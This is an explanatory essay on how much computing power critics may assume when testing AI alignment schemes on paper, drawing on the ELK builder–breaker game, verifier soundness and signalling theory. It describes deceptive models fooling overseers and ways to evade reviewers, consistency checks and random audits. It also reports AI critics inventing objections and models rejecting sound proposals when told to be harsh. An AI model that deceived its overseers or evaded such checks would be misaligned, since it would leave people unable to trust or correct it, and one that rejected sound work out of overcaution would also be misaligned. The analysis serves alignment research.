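# How much computing power a critic may assume when looking for failures in AI alignment schemes

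## What does a critic of an alignment scheme assume about the model?

An alignment scheme is a method of training or supervising an AI model so that it does what its developers intend. Researchers often test a scheme on paper before anyone builds it. One person proposes the scheme, and another, the critic, tries to describe a model that would go through the whole procedure and still deceive the people in charge. These tests are quick and can cover models that nobody has trained yet. Their results depend heavily on what the critic may assume about the imagined model, above all how much computing power it has.

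Suppose someone proposes that a human reviewer, helped by a weaker model, should read every answer from a powerful model and reject any that look wrong. A critic replies that the powerful model searches every possible answer for one that fools the reviewer. The proposer objects that no model could do this, because an answer of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10^400 forms, while the observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms. The proposer is right about the full search, but the critic may not need it. One misleading answer is enough, and a model might learn during training which mistakes reviewers tend to miss and produce those directly. Whether the proposer's objection holds depends on how much computation this would take, which neither of them has specified.

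### The builder–breaker game

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) for the Alignment Research Center, sets rules for such exchanges. It treats them as a game between a builder, who proposes a scheme, and a breaker, who describes a case in which the scheme fails. "Latent knowledge" means facts that a model has inferred but that do not show in its output.

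The running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the machinery. Its core component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to humans. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can produce footage that looks just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. So the developers add a second component, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

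They can train the reporter only on cases where humans are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator reports what the model has inferred about the world. A human simulator predicts what a human would believe after watching the footage, and reports that. Their answers differ when the diamond is gone and no human could tell.

One round of the game runs as follows:

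1. The builder proposes a training strategy. In the SmartVault round, the strategy is to train the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which is a description of how the model and the humans might reason. Here both use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, but not the same one.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the training ought to produce in that case, namely the direct translator.
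4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead, namely the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder has to find a new strategy.

For a counterexample to count, the reporter must give a wrong answer and the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, for instance because it can predict what humans would say about all sorts of hypothetical cases. The answer must also be plainly wrong. A thief stealing the diamond and leaving a fake is a fair test, but a thief replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond is still there. Finally, the model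 must know that its answer is wrong. The clearest evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

These conditions rest on judgment. According to one reply in the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the ELK report, the Alignment Research Center has no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but current schemes fail in cases where nobody would dispute the verdict. In the same thread, a reader proposed measuring how far a state in the machine's model lies from a state in the human's model. The reply, a good example of a breaker at work, was to imagine a box that simulates what the human expects to see and feeds the result to the camera. By the reader's measure, that state would be indistinguishable from the honest one. The counterexample doesn't assume extravagant computing power, because it needs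 a simulation of a human's expectations but no search through every possible answer.

The builder's main defence is to demand details. Christiano and colleagues accept a vague counterexample, as mathematicians accept an informal proof, as long as its author could make it precise on request. If the breaker has modelled human learning too crudely, the builder may name the missing feature and ask for a test case that includes it. In one of Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples, the breaker supposes that humans, even with AI assistants, cannot learn some fact about the world that the model learned in training. The builder might ask whether humans could learn it through particular experiments, and the breaker may keep answering "no". The builder then has to find a contradiction in those answers or give a general argument that humans can learn whatever a model can learn in training.

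Christiano and colleagues use "implausible" in a narrow sense. They admit that no real model reasons with one tidy Bayes net, but they hold that a strategy must work in that case anyway, however unlikely it is, because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. They want schemes that keep working after models become more capable than the people who check them. They do exclude some cases, such as a reporter that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary training techniques to deal with it.

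Christiano described the same method in *My research methodology*, which includes a story that failed this test. The scheme under attack searched for models of the world that humans could understand. As breaker, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms and reads the camera data directly from the simulation. The story turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the scene and cannot simulate itself in full detail. But a model that reasons at a lower level than humans do, or merely in a way alien to them, causes much the same trouble without the impossible simulation. A builder may also dismiss a story in which the model is too weak, for instance one that cannot use language. A builder may dismiss a story about a very strong model only if the story contradicts itself, something known about the world, or an assumption that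 the players have agreed to add.

These rules exclude the search through 10^400 answers, so the breaker would have to present the shorter route instead. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the researcher Abram Demski treats the game as a division of labour between two people who both want a sound plan. A builder who finds a counterexample improbable should also write down the assumption that rules it out. "No model could do this" would then become a statement about how much computation a model may use on an answer, and the breaker could attack that statement directly. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk*, which recommends the game to newcomers, points out that this way of thinking is called threat modelling in computer security.

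### What the critic can inflate, and what the overseer has

From here on, an unbounded model is an imagined model that may use any finite amount of computation, memory and search. A bounded model must stay within a stated limit. "Computing power" covers several different resources, so a critic who assumes more of one can easily misunderstand a builder who has another in mind.

Training compute is the arithmetic done to shape a model before anyone uses it. More of it can give the model more knowledge of the world, including knowledge of what reviewers overlook. Compute per answer is the arithmetic the finished model does to produce a single reply. The ELK problem statement requires a successful scheme to use roughly as much training compute as the same model would need without the scheme, and to produce a model that runs in roughly the same time.

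The number of reasoning steps a model can take in sequence is different from its total compute. A thousand copies of a model running in parallel use a lot of compute, but none of them can build on a result that another has not reached yet. Some problems need a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, and extra copies do little to shorten that chain.

Memory across sessions is whatever a system stores in one conversation and reads back in another. It can change behaviour even when the model and the question stay the same. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, that assessed a sound business argument. With no saved notes, the agent called the argument reasonable and asserted no flaws in ten trials. With a note from an earlier session in which a user had asked for harsh criticism, it asserted flaws in all ten. A critic who assumes unlimited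 memory also assumes that every past conversation can affect the present answer, including those in which an overseer revealed how the checks work.

The amount of search a system does is the number of candidate answers or plans it tries before settling on one. Trying them all is called brute force. Christiano and colleagues ask readers to picture the SmartVault's planner as a brute-force search, but only for simplicity. A more realistic planner would use learned guesses about where to look and examine a tiny share of the possibilities.

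Knowledge of algorithms is the hardest of these to cap, because it changes how much of the others a task requires. A computer may have to check every entry to find a name in an unsorted list of a million. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program that repeatedly checks the middle entry and discards the half that cannot contain the name needs at most twenty checks. A limit on chips or electricity does not limit such methods. Claiming that the model "knows a faster method" is different from claiming that it has a bigger computer, so the builder should ask which the critic means.

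The overseer consists of the humans who judge the model and the weaker models and checking tools they use. Human time is limited, and the weaker models can miss things the stronger one understands. The tools range from cameras and software tests to programs that check mathematical proofs line by line. Overseers also have advantages other than computing power. They choose the training data and the questions. They can run the same model on two nearly identical situations and compare its answers, which can help expose a human simulator if humans can see the tampering in only one of them. They can also examine the network's internal activity.

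The capability gap is the difference between the model and its overseer in compute, memory, search or knowledge. The ELK game limits this gap because the builder's allowance for extra computation grows with the model's training compute. The scheme has to be competitive, which means it may need only a little more computation than training the same model without it. If the breaker doubles the training compute, the allowance also grows, although a reviewer still has the same number of hours in a day. A critic who makes the model unbounded but leaves the overseer unchanged removes the limit on the gap, and is playing a harsher game than the one in the ELK report.

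### Some terms from the theory of computation

Computer scientists have studied contests between a strong liar and a weak checker since the 1980s, and later sections borrow their vocabulary, starting with two terms for how work grows with the size of a problem. A task takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes about 100 × 100 = 10,000 small multiplications, and doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. A task takes exponential time if each small increase in size multiplies the work. For example, adding one binary digit to a cipher's key doubles the number of keys to try. A computer that tests a billion billion keys per second would need about 40,000 years to try every 100-digit binary key. When a critic has the model "try everything", the model nearly always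 needs exponential time.

A prover is a powerful party that makes a claim, and a verifier is a weaker party that checks it. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) gives the example of a mobile phone that monitors the work of an untrusted supercomputer. In the standard setting, the verifier is honest and has limited resources, while the prover may lie. The verifier needs a guarantee called soundness, which means that a cheating prover has only a small probability of getting a false claim accepted.

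Statistical soundness holds however much computing power the prover has. Suppose the supercomputer multiplies two square grids of numbers (matrices), each with 10,000 rows and columns, and sends the phone the result. Repeating the multiplication by the ordinary method would take the phone about a trillion steps. Instead, the phone can draw a random list of 10,000 zeros and ones, multiply it through the original grids and separately through the claimed result, and compare the two answers. That takes about 300 million steps. If the result is wrong anywhere, the comparison exposes the error at least half the time, and repeating the check with twenty fresh lists reduces the chance of a miss to less than one in a million. This is the simplest form of a check named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, which Thaler also covers. More computing power does not help the supercomputer cheat,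 because it must send its result before the phone draws the lists.

Computational soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. In another of Thaler's examples, Alice picks a secret password, scrambles it with a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and publishes the result. She can later identify herself by proving that she knows a password that scrambles to the published text. An impostor with enough computing power could pass as Alice by trying passwords until one fitted. The check therefore relies on a hardness assumption, which is an unproved belief that nobody can solve a certain problem (here, reversing the function) within a given amount of computation. Cryptographers reserve the word "proof" for protocols that withstand a prover with any amount of computing power, and call the weaker kind "arguments". A critic who assumes a model with unlimited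 computing power therefore rules out safeguards like the password check, but not those like the matrix check, where extra computing power doesn't help the model cheat.

An oracle is a source of answers that a computation can query but not look inside. For example, a program that designs medicines might send a compound to a laboratory and receive the word "toxic" or "safe". Theorists count the query as one step and ignore how the laboratory reaches its answer. A theory of oversight can treat human judgment as an oracle in the same way. Even unlimited computation cannot replace an oracle if the answer does not follow from information the program already has.

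### When the critic is itself an AI

Human critics get tired, and their colleagues remember their bad objections, but a language model will produce a hundredth counterexample as readily as the first. In a comment on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the researcher Alex Turner complained that even among humans, the game can push builders toward a narrow and contorted set of solutions as they design around one speculative danger after another. An AI critic can raise enough objections to cause this in an afternoon.

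AI systems already do some of the builder's work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to counter ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The researchers could use public benchmarks to see which methods worked, but no such benchmark exists for a claim about an imaginary model.

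*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), the nearest experiment on AI critics, tested philosophical definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend" and "game". Starting from a simple definition, one language model proposed a counterexample and another repaired the definition, for up to 50 rounds per concept. The critic kept producing counterexamples, but the share of valid ones fell from 48% to 9%. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95, and their accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The model that judged validity was also too lenient, accepting 60% of a sample of 60 counterexamples, while human raters accepted 32% on average. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The results are still a warning for alignment work, because the model in the builder's role kept adding clauses to answer objections that were mostly unfounded.

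Telling a model to be tough can make its judgements less accurate, and a developer who asks an AI to break a scheme is giving it much the same instruction. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge 1,099 proposals for machine-learning research, using human reviewers' scores as the reference. Under a neutral prompt, the models passed 74% of the weak proposals on average. When told to presume a proposal weak unless it was clearly strong, they passed only about 20% of the weak proposals, but they also recognised only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every sound proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate overall, so the effect depends on the model.

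AI critics do better where someone can check what they say. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that critics made up objections to correct answers in 3 to 11% of cases on programming problems and in under 2% on another benchmark. It advises judges to treat an objection as evidence to check. *RLAC* (2025) builds the check into training. The critic names a likely failure, such as a factual error, and an outside validator determines whether it is there.

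A validator cannot test an objection that assumes an unlimited model, because no such model exists to run. The objection also fits any scheme in which somebody checks an output, whether that is a reviewer, a weaker model or a person watching a camera feed, since the critic can always add that the model searched for an output that would pass. An AI critic can therefore raise it against every proposal and change only the details. But a builder who rejects all such objections will miss the few that have a version that needs little computation, like the model in the opening exchange that has learned what reviewers miss. It is safer to require the critic to say what the model computes and roughly how many steps that takes.

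## Why would a critic assume a model without limits, and what speaks against it?

A critic who has to state how much computation a model does may pick a number that is too low. Developers keep building larger models, and a scheme that works for current models may not work for later ones. Some alignment researchers therefore ask for a scheme that would work for any model, however much computation it does.

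Critics often conflate assuming that training has produced an inconvenient model with assuming that the model has unlimited computing power. A model can be inconvenient without unlimited computing power. For example, the human simulator only has to predict what a person would believe, which is a modest task for a strong model. Most published arguments for worst-case thinking defend assuming an inconvenient model, and fewer justify assuming unlimited computing power.

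### Schemes that must outlast the next model

Christiano and colleagues insist on the worst case because they fear that a strategy suited to human-level AI will stop working soon after AI passes that level, before anyone can develop another. A method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail as soon as models overtake people in a few important skills. Researchers might get little warning, because they can hardly study the failure until models are strong enough to cause it.

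*The Problem*, an essay on AI that surpasses human abilities, uses the board game Go to show how quickly AI can overtake people. Within a year, Go programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. Go suits computers unusually well, since a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won. Language models have improved more gradually, and in different skills at different times.

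Christiano still held a version of the argument in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, written on his return as executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), he gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Monitoring would break down once people with untrustworthy AI advisers could no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when someone pointed it out. He had no idea when that would happen, and thought many methods could fail together. He also doubted that watching them fail would suggest replacements, because a model capable of taking over might only do the same things as today's models, more skilfully.

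None of this requires unlimited computing power. A scheme that works "however far models are scaled" has to work at whatever finite size developers reach. In the ELK game, the builder's budget also grows with the model. In one counterexample, Christiano and colleagues first imagine a reporter that makes perfect inferences. They then note that perfect inference would take an intractable amount of computation, and substitute a reporter that does the best it can.

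### How far-fetched may a failure story be?

In the comments under *My research methodology*, the researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano when a failure story is good enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows it is implausible, which he called "a pretty low bar". Most techniques for avoiding misalignment depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they behave in new situations. He wants a scheme that works whatever those facts turn out to be.

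Another commenter placed this standard on a scale with five steps, according to what would satisfy a researcher that a scheme is safe:

1. **Naive:** there is a story about how the scheme works. The commenter expected many AI labs to stop here.
2. **Typical-case:** the researcher has looked hard for failures, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome. The commenter expected this of the better labs.
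3. **Worst-case:** the researcher has looked hard and cannot think of a plausible failure. The commenter put Christiano here.
4. **Ordinary paranoia:** the researcher cannot think of a failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset:** the researcher can also write out an argument that the scheme will not fail, using concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

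Christiano saw little difference between worst-case thinking and ordinary paranoia. He saw no need for a firm line between them because, as work on a scheme continues, the best remaining failure story should become less plausible until nobody could take it seriously. He treated the written argument as a later stage of the same work, when someone who has long failed to find a failure story can start asking why there isn't one. He also expected experiments to replace this kind of theory as researchers moved further along the scale.

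An unbounded model goes beyond all five steps. Searching through 10^400 answers is physically impossible, so even a paranoid researcher may ignore it. A researcher with a security mindset can use "no computer will ever carry out 10^400 steps" as a premise, since it is concrete and almost certainly true. A critic who insists on the full search applies a standard that nobody in the exchange proposed.

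The low bar also doesn't tell a researcher when to give up on a scheme. Christiano worked for years on iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by handing parts of them to AI assistants, and developers then train a new AI to match the whole team. He thinks he could always tell a story about how it might fail. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like it could work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he had decided it needed fundamental additions. Failure stories alone didn't settle whether to give up on the scheme, so he also had to judge how much of it would survive the repairs. He admits there is no clean line between a big change and a new algorithm.

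### The omnipotence test

In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and asks developers to suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. He says they should treat it as a bug if the AI might then do harm.

The test examines the AI's design and doesn't predict that any AI will become omnipotent. Yudkowsky compares it to a fault in rocket software. If NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and make the engines explode, its engineers would fix the code even if the next alignment were a century away, because the fault would show that the program handles some general case wrongly. Likewise, if only ignorance or weakness stops an AI from doing harm, something is already wrong with it.

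An AI can pass the test without using its new powers well, because it is allowed to stop. If programmers plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button, they are relying on being able to react faster than any gain. Yudkowsky would have the AI detect the gain itself and pause until someone approves it. He also prefers an AI that takes only approved kinds of action to one that avoids forbidden kinds, because the first leaves new options off limits until people approve them.

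Yudkowsky reserves realistic estimates of an AI's power for what he calls the second line of defence. For example, after designing an AI that doesn't try to contact the outside world, developers might still put its hardware in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The enclosure only helps if the AI has no other way out, but Yudkowsky accepts that kind of guess in a backup.

The test is harder to apply to today's models because nobody writes their goals line by line. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would write a program that in some sense wants to hurt them, but developers need checks to find out what training has produced. They can't treat those checks only as a backup for a harmless design if they need them to get that design in the first place. The test is a good description of the model to aim for, but developers can't use it to determine how powerful a dishonest model their checks must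 withstand.

### Six reasons to plan for the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the researcher Buck Shlegeris separates six reasons for assuming that things will go badly, because people often confuse them. The last column below applies each reason to the assumption of unlimited computing power.

| Reason | Why assume the worst? | Does it support unlimited computing power? |
|---|---|---|
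| Something is optimising against you | Harmful actions may be rare, but a misaligned AI will look for them | Partly: it supports a strong search, but not a search that always succeeds |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Training isn't hostile, but most of the models it could find may be misaligned | No: what matters is how common the bad models are |
| You want a general solution | A scheme that works under harsh assumptions also works under milder ones | Yes, unless the harsh assumptions make the problem impossible |
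| You want your work to matter most | Optimists can do most good by preparing for worse cases than they expect | Rarely: work on a nearly hopeless case changes little |
| Many unlikely failures add up | A hundred independent failures with a 1% chance each cause trouble 63% of the time | No: each failure needs its own fix |
| People plan too optimistically | Projects tend to go worse than their planners expect | Only a margin of safety |

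Shlegeris illustrates optimisation with an AI that proposes actions and ten smart people who check them for hidden traps. He expects the AI to find a trap that the people miss, however rare such traps are. He says he would change his mind if someone showed that nothing is selecting for harmful actions, that no harmful actions exist, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find. The last of these depends on how much search the model can do, so a critic who assumes an unbounded model rules out a reply that Shlegeris considers legitimate.

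He also admits he was wrong to treat the training process as if it were as adversarial as the model. A misaligned model may try every way around the safeguards, so blocking only some of them achieves little. But training isn't adversarial, and if half the models it might find were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting one. A critic who describes an all-powerful deceptive model therefore still has to explain why training would produce it.

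The most direct reason to assume unlimited computing power is the wish for a general solution. Shlegeris compares this wish to the invention of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets using a published key. Cryptographers assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody is listening, because a method that works in that case also works in easier ones. But they did not assume that the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power, which would defeat any public-key method, just as it would defeat Alice's password check. Methods designed under these assumptions now protect most internet traffic.

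Wanting to do work that matters can even be a reason not to assume an unbounded model. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as alignment research advances. On the standard version of that curve, if the chance of disaster is p, a small amount of progress reduces it in proportion to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work reduces the chance of disaster about 25 times as much when p is 50%. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore prepare for worse cases than they expect. But they gain little by preparing for a model that beats nearly every scheme, because p is then close to 100%.

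In a suggestion that Shlegeris includes, Mary Phuong reduces the list to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to concentrate on cases where they do. A critic who assumes an unbounded model to look for a general solution is deciding which cases to concentrate on, and doesn't have to believe that such a model is likely.

### When one part of a system outgrows another

In *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant asks whether a proposal still works, or at least fails gracefully, when the AI becomes more capable, when it becomes less capable, and when one part of it improves faster than another. He calls robustness to the last of these changes robustness to relative scale. In his example, one part of a system suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester improves faster than the verifier, it may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

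Suppose the verifier wrongly passes one harmful plan in a million, and a hostile suggester can tell in advance which plans will pass. If the suggester considers 1,000 random harmful plans, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that passes. If it considers 10 million, it is almost certain to find one. A better verifier, which passes only one harmful plan in ten billion, brings the chance for 10 million plans back down to about 0.1%. The danger depends on how many plans the suggester can consider relative to the verifier's error rate, so a critic can demonstrate it without assuming the suggester has unlimited computing power.

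One commenter objected that developers can often measure the parts' relative capabilities. The commenter's own scheme probably needed only the assumption that a model doesn't get much better from one training update to the next. Another replied that this assumption isn't enough when the parts have different tasks, because training could improve a model's ability to suggest plans faster than its ability to check them. The first commenter agreed that such a weak assumption is rarely enough in those cases.

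Christiano raised a similar doubt about the omnipotence test. He asked whether a system with many parts must stay safe if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. He thought this desirable but ambitious, and did not expect large gaps between parts to go unnoticed in normal operation. The reply was that the AI should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit that part or shut down safely. But to detect this, even the stricter position needs a threshold for how large a gap is too large, and Christiano had argued that one can state a safe gap fairly precisely.

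Garrabrant admits that robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve. He writes that people may have to rely on systems that lack it and take care not to push them too far.

### What does a defeat by an unlimited model prove?

If no deceptive model with a given amount of compute can beat a scheme, none with less compute can either. But beating the scheme with an unbounded model shows only that some amount of compute is enough, and that amount could be an hour on a laptop or more than is physically possible. An unbounded model can also beat nearly any scheme that relies on checking outputs, so its success doesn't help the critic tell a careful checker from a careless one.

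Christiano's best answer is that the search can produce a useful result even if he finds no algorithm that survives. In that case, he tries to combine the failure stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible, which he calls a second "victory condition". Such an account could show which extra assumptions a working scheme needs.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a recent case. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that an observer with limited computing power learns nothing from the code beyond what the program does when it runs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's researchers therefore plan to watch the model during training and record each structure as it forms. The researchers learned from this obstacle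 what extra information they needed. But the obstacle arises because the observer's computing power is limited, and it doesn't require a model with unlimited power.

Unlimited computing power can be more instructive when the builder has it, because a builder who still can't solve the problem is confused about what it requires. The essay *Unbounded analysis* gives chess as an example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by examining every legal continuation, although no real computer could run it. A computer didn't beat the world champion until 47 years later, but Shannon already knew what the machine had to work out. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because he lacked the idea of searching through possible moves.

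John Wentworth applies the same reasoning to alignment in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020). Because compute and data keep getting cheaper, he looks for the problems that would remain if both were free. A commenter objected that some failures might appear only at that extreme. Wentworth answered that removing a limit can't make a problem harder, since the solver can ignore the extra resources. This holds only if the solver gets those resources. If only the model gets unlimited computing power, the solver faces a stronger opponent, and a solvable problem can become impossible.

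### When more power hides a failure

An unlimited model isn't always the worst case. Garrabrant describes an AI that predicts what people would approve of and acts on the predictions. It would take only actions those people would approve of if its predictions were perfect, but if they are slightly wrong and build on one another, it may end up pursuing what looks like a random goal. A critic who assumes unlimited ability would miss this failure.

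*My research methodology* contains a subtler example. Training finds a good model of the physical world through a long search over possible models. The finished AI has far less compute per answer than training used, so it can't repeat the search, and the intermediate results are too numerous to store in its weights. AI assistants therefore can't split the work into pieces and explain it to a human overseer. If every part of the system had unlimited compute, the assistants could repeat the search and the failure would disappear.

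The most serious objection to the phrase "unlimited model" is that it doesn't specify which resource made the scheme fail, which developers need to know to choose a remedy. If a model defeats the scheme because it knows what reviewers overlook, developers might bring in new reviewers or keep past reviews out of its training data. If it does so by trying millions of answers, they might limit its attempts or vary the checks at random.

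A critic can meet this objection by using the unlimited model only as a first test. If a scheme passes, nobody has to estimate the model's resources. If it fails, the critic restores the limits one at a time to see which one prevents the failure. Christiano's method allows something similar, since it lets the players add an assumption that rules out some failure stories.

### Is the goal out of reach?

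Even a critic who keeps track of resources may be asking builders for something impossible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano accepts that worst-case alignment "may just be an impossible task" and puts the chance of finding a strategy that appears to work at 25–50%. The ELK report puts his odds of solving ELK in the worst case at perhaps 50%. He reasons that researchers can usually either solve a problem in theoretical computer science or explain clearly why they can't. He also admits that alignment is less precise than those problems, which is a reason for doubt.

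In *Returning to ARC*, he gives about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals are to explain the behaviour of neural networks, so the figure can't be compared directly with his earlier ones. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers worthwhile. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

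David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the full plan will work. He gives it a much lower chance than the 10–20% he says ARC's researchers usually gave, but he thinks the attempt might still produce a useful practical technique. In comments from 2026, Christiano replied that the plan had become bolder and easier to prove wrong, so ARC would succeed or fail sooner.

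This makes a reasonable case for a few people to pursue worst-case schemes, but it doesn't justify holding everyone to that standard. Christiano himself now thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, and a little into fundamentally new methods.

### What each side would have to concede

Defenders of the unlimited model would have to accept that some schemes are worth using even though they know how those schemes could be broken in theory. Banks already rely on ciphers that an unlimited attacker could break. A failure story that needs more computation than anyone could ever perform is not a reason to avoid using a scheme.

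People who prefer realistic limits would have to accept that a limit can stop being accurate. Yudkowsky warns that developers can't be extremely confident about the most an advanced AI could do, and a better algorithm can make a task need little computing power without new hardware. Anyone who relies on a limit should therefore say in advance what evidence would show that a model has passed it, and what developers would do then. They might suspend a model already in use until someone has tested the scheme again.

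## What makes a signal hard to fake, and which signals survive an unbounded model?

A limit on a model's resources protects people only if one of their checks relies on that limit. Suppose a company asks a model whether a supplier's invoices are genuine, and the model says yes. A dishonest model can say yes as easily as an honest one, so the company can't tell from the answer whether the model is honest. It needs a hard-to-fake signal, which is evidence of honesty that a dishonest model could produce only with resources or information the company assumes the model lacks.

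### The cost condition

Economists have studied this problem in people using signalling games, in which one player knows something the other doesn't and sends a message, and the other decides how to act on it. In a separating equilibrium (*Signaling Games*, 2007), different types of sender send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart.

The best-known example is the economist Michael Spence's 1973 argument about degrees, which Collins summarises in *Economists 1, Biologists 0*. Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree, but not how productive the applicant is. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $100,000, and costs a productive worker $60,000 in fees and effort but an unproductive worker $150,000. Then only productive workers will get one. If it costs everyone $60,000, unproductive workers will get degrees too, and employers will learn nothing from them.

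For a model, the budget takes the place of the extra pay. A signal separates honest models from dishonest ones when

cost of the honest signal ≤ the model's budget < cost of faking it.

A signal that takes a million steps to produce honestly and a trillion to fake works against a model that can run a billion steps, but not against one that can run ten trillion. An unbounded model can run any finite number of steps, so every signal that relies only on the computation needed to fake it fails against such a model.

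An honest signal can take few resources to produce. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* recounts biologists' long argument about this. According to the Handicap Principle, a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because it takes a lot of resources to grow. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, reject the idea that this investment itself keeps signals honest. This is good news for overseers, because only faking has to take a lot of work, and a competitive scheme can't require much extra work from honest models.

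### What protects each signal?

The table sorts some common signals by what a faker would need.

| Signal | What a faker needs | Does it survive an unbounded model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption or a digital signature | Enough computation to find the key | No |
| A strict time limit | Enough computation to invent a lie in time | No |
| A story that must fit many known facts | Enough computation to find a lie that fits | No, unless no such lie exists |
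| Secret random checks against the truth | Advance knowledge of which answers the overseer will check | Yes |
| An independent sensor | Access to the sensor | It depends on what the model can do in the world |

A digital signature shows that a message came from someone who holds a secret key. An overseer might sign a log of the model's actions so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. An unbounded model could work out the key and sign a false log. A better algorithm can also make forgery easier. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens the HAWK signature scheme.

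Some encryption survives even an unbounded model. With a one-time pad, two people share a random list of shifts, one for each letter of a message, and use it only once. A model that intercepts a five-letter message can try every possible list, but it will get every possible five-letter word. "SOUND" and "FRAUD" fit equally well, and more computation can't determine which is right because the model lacks the necessary information.

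A time limit works if an honest model can report what it already knows while a dishonest one has to invent something. It fails if the critic assumes the model can do any amount of computation before the deadline. Extra processors alone may not defeat the limit if inventing something takes a long chain of dependent steps.

The computation needed to fake a consistent story is easier to calculate. A genuine invoice agrees with independent records, such as bank statements and delivery logs, without any search. Suppose a model instead makes up invoices at random, and each has an even chance of agreeing with each of 40 such records. The model would need about 2^40 attempts, or roughly a trillion, to find one that matches them all, and a billion attempts would give it about a 0.1% chance. Ten more records would make the search about a thousand times longer.

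This calculation makes the overseer look safer than it is, because a competent forger doesn't guess. A model that has seen the records needs very little computation to write an invoice that matches them. The consistency checks proposed for ELK face a similar difficulty. The records stop an unbounded model only if no false invoice agrees with all of them.

### Ninety random checks

Suppose the model has answered 10,000 questions about invoices, and 5% of its answers are false. An auditor draws 90 answers at random and checks each against the truth, for example by counting the goods in the warehouse. Each answer drawn has a 95% chance of being true, so the chance that the auditor finds no false answers is 0.95^90, or about 1%.

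The model's computing power doesn't affect this calculation because the model's answers are fixed before the random draw, as in the phone's matrix check. If the auditor announced the sample first, the model could report those 90 invoices correctly and misreport the rest.

The draw has to be random, and numbers that merely look random can be easy to reproduce. A US cryptographic standard adopted in 2000 includes "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. The best available explanation was that an employee had made them from a joke about giving Bob and Jerry a raise. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that they were "just timestamps". Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by rewriting the algorithm, which fed the time on the computer's clock into an ordinary random number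 generator.

The discovery doesn't endanger the standard, because the seeds were never secret. But if an auditor drew samples this way, a model that had seen a few earlier draws could predict the next one by trying every possible starting second, of which a year has about 31.5 million. A better generator would stop a bounded model, but an unbounded one could still try every key if all the draws came from one short key. The auditor would do better to roll dice or use physical noise.

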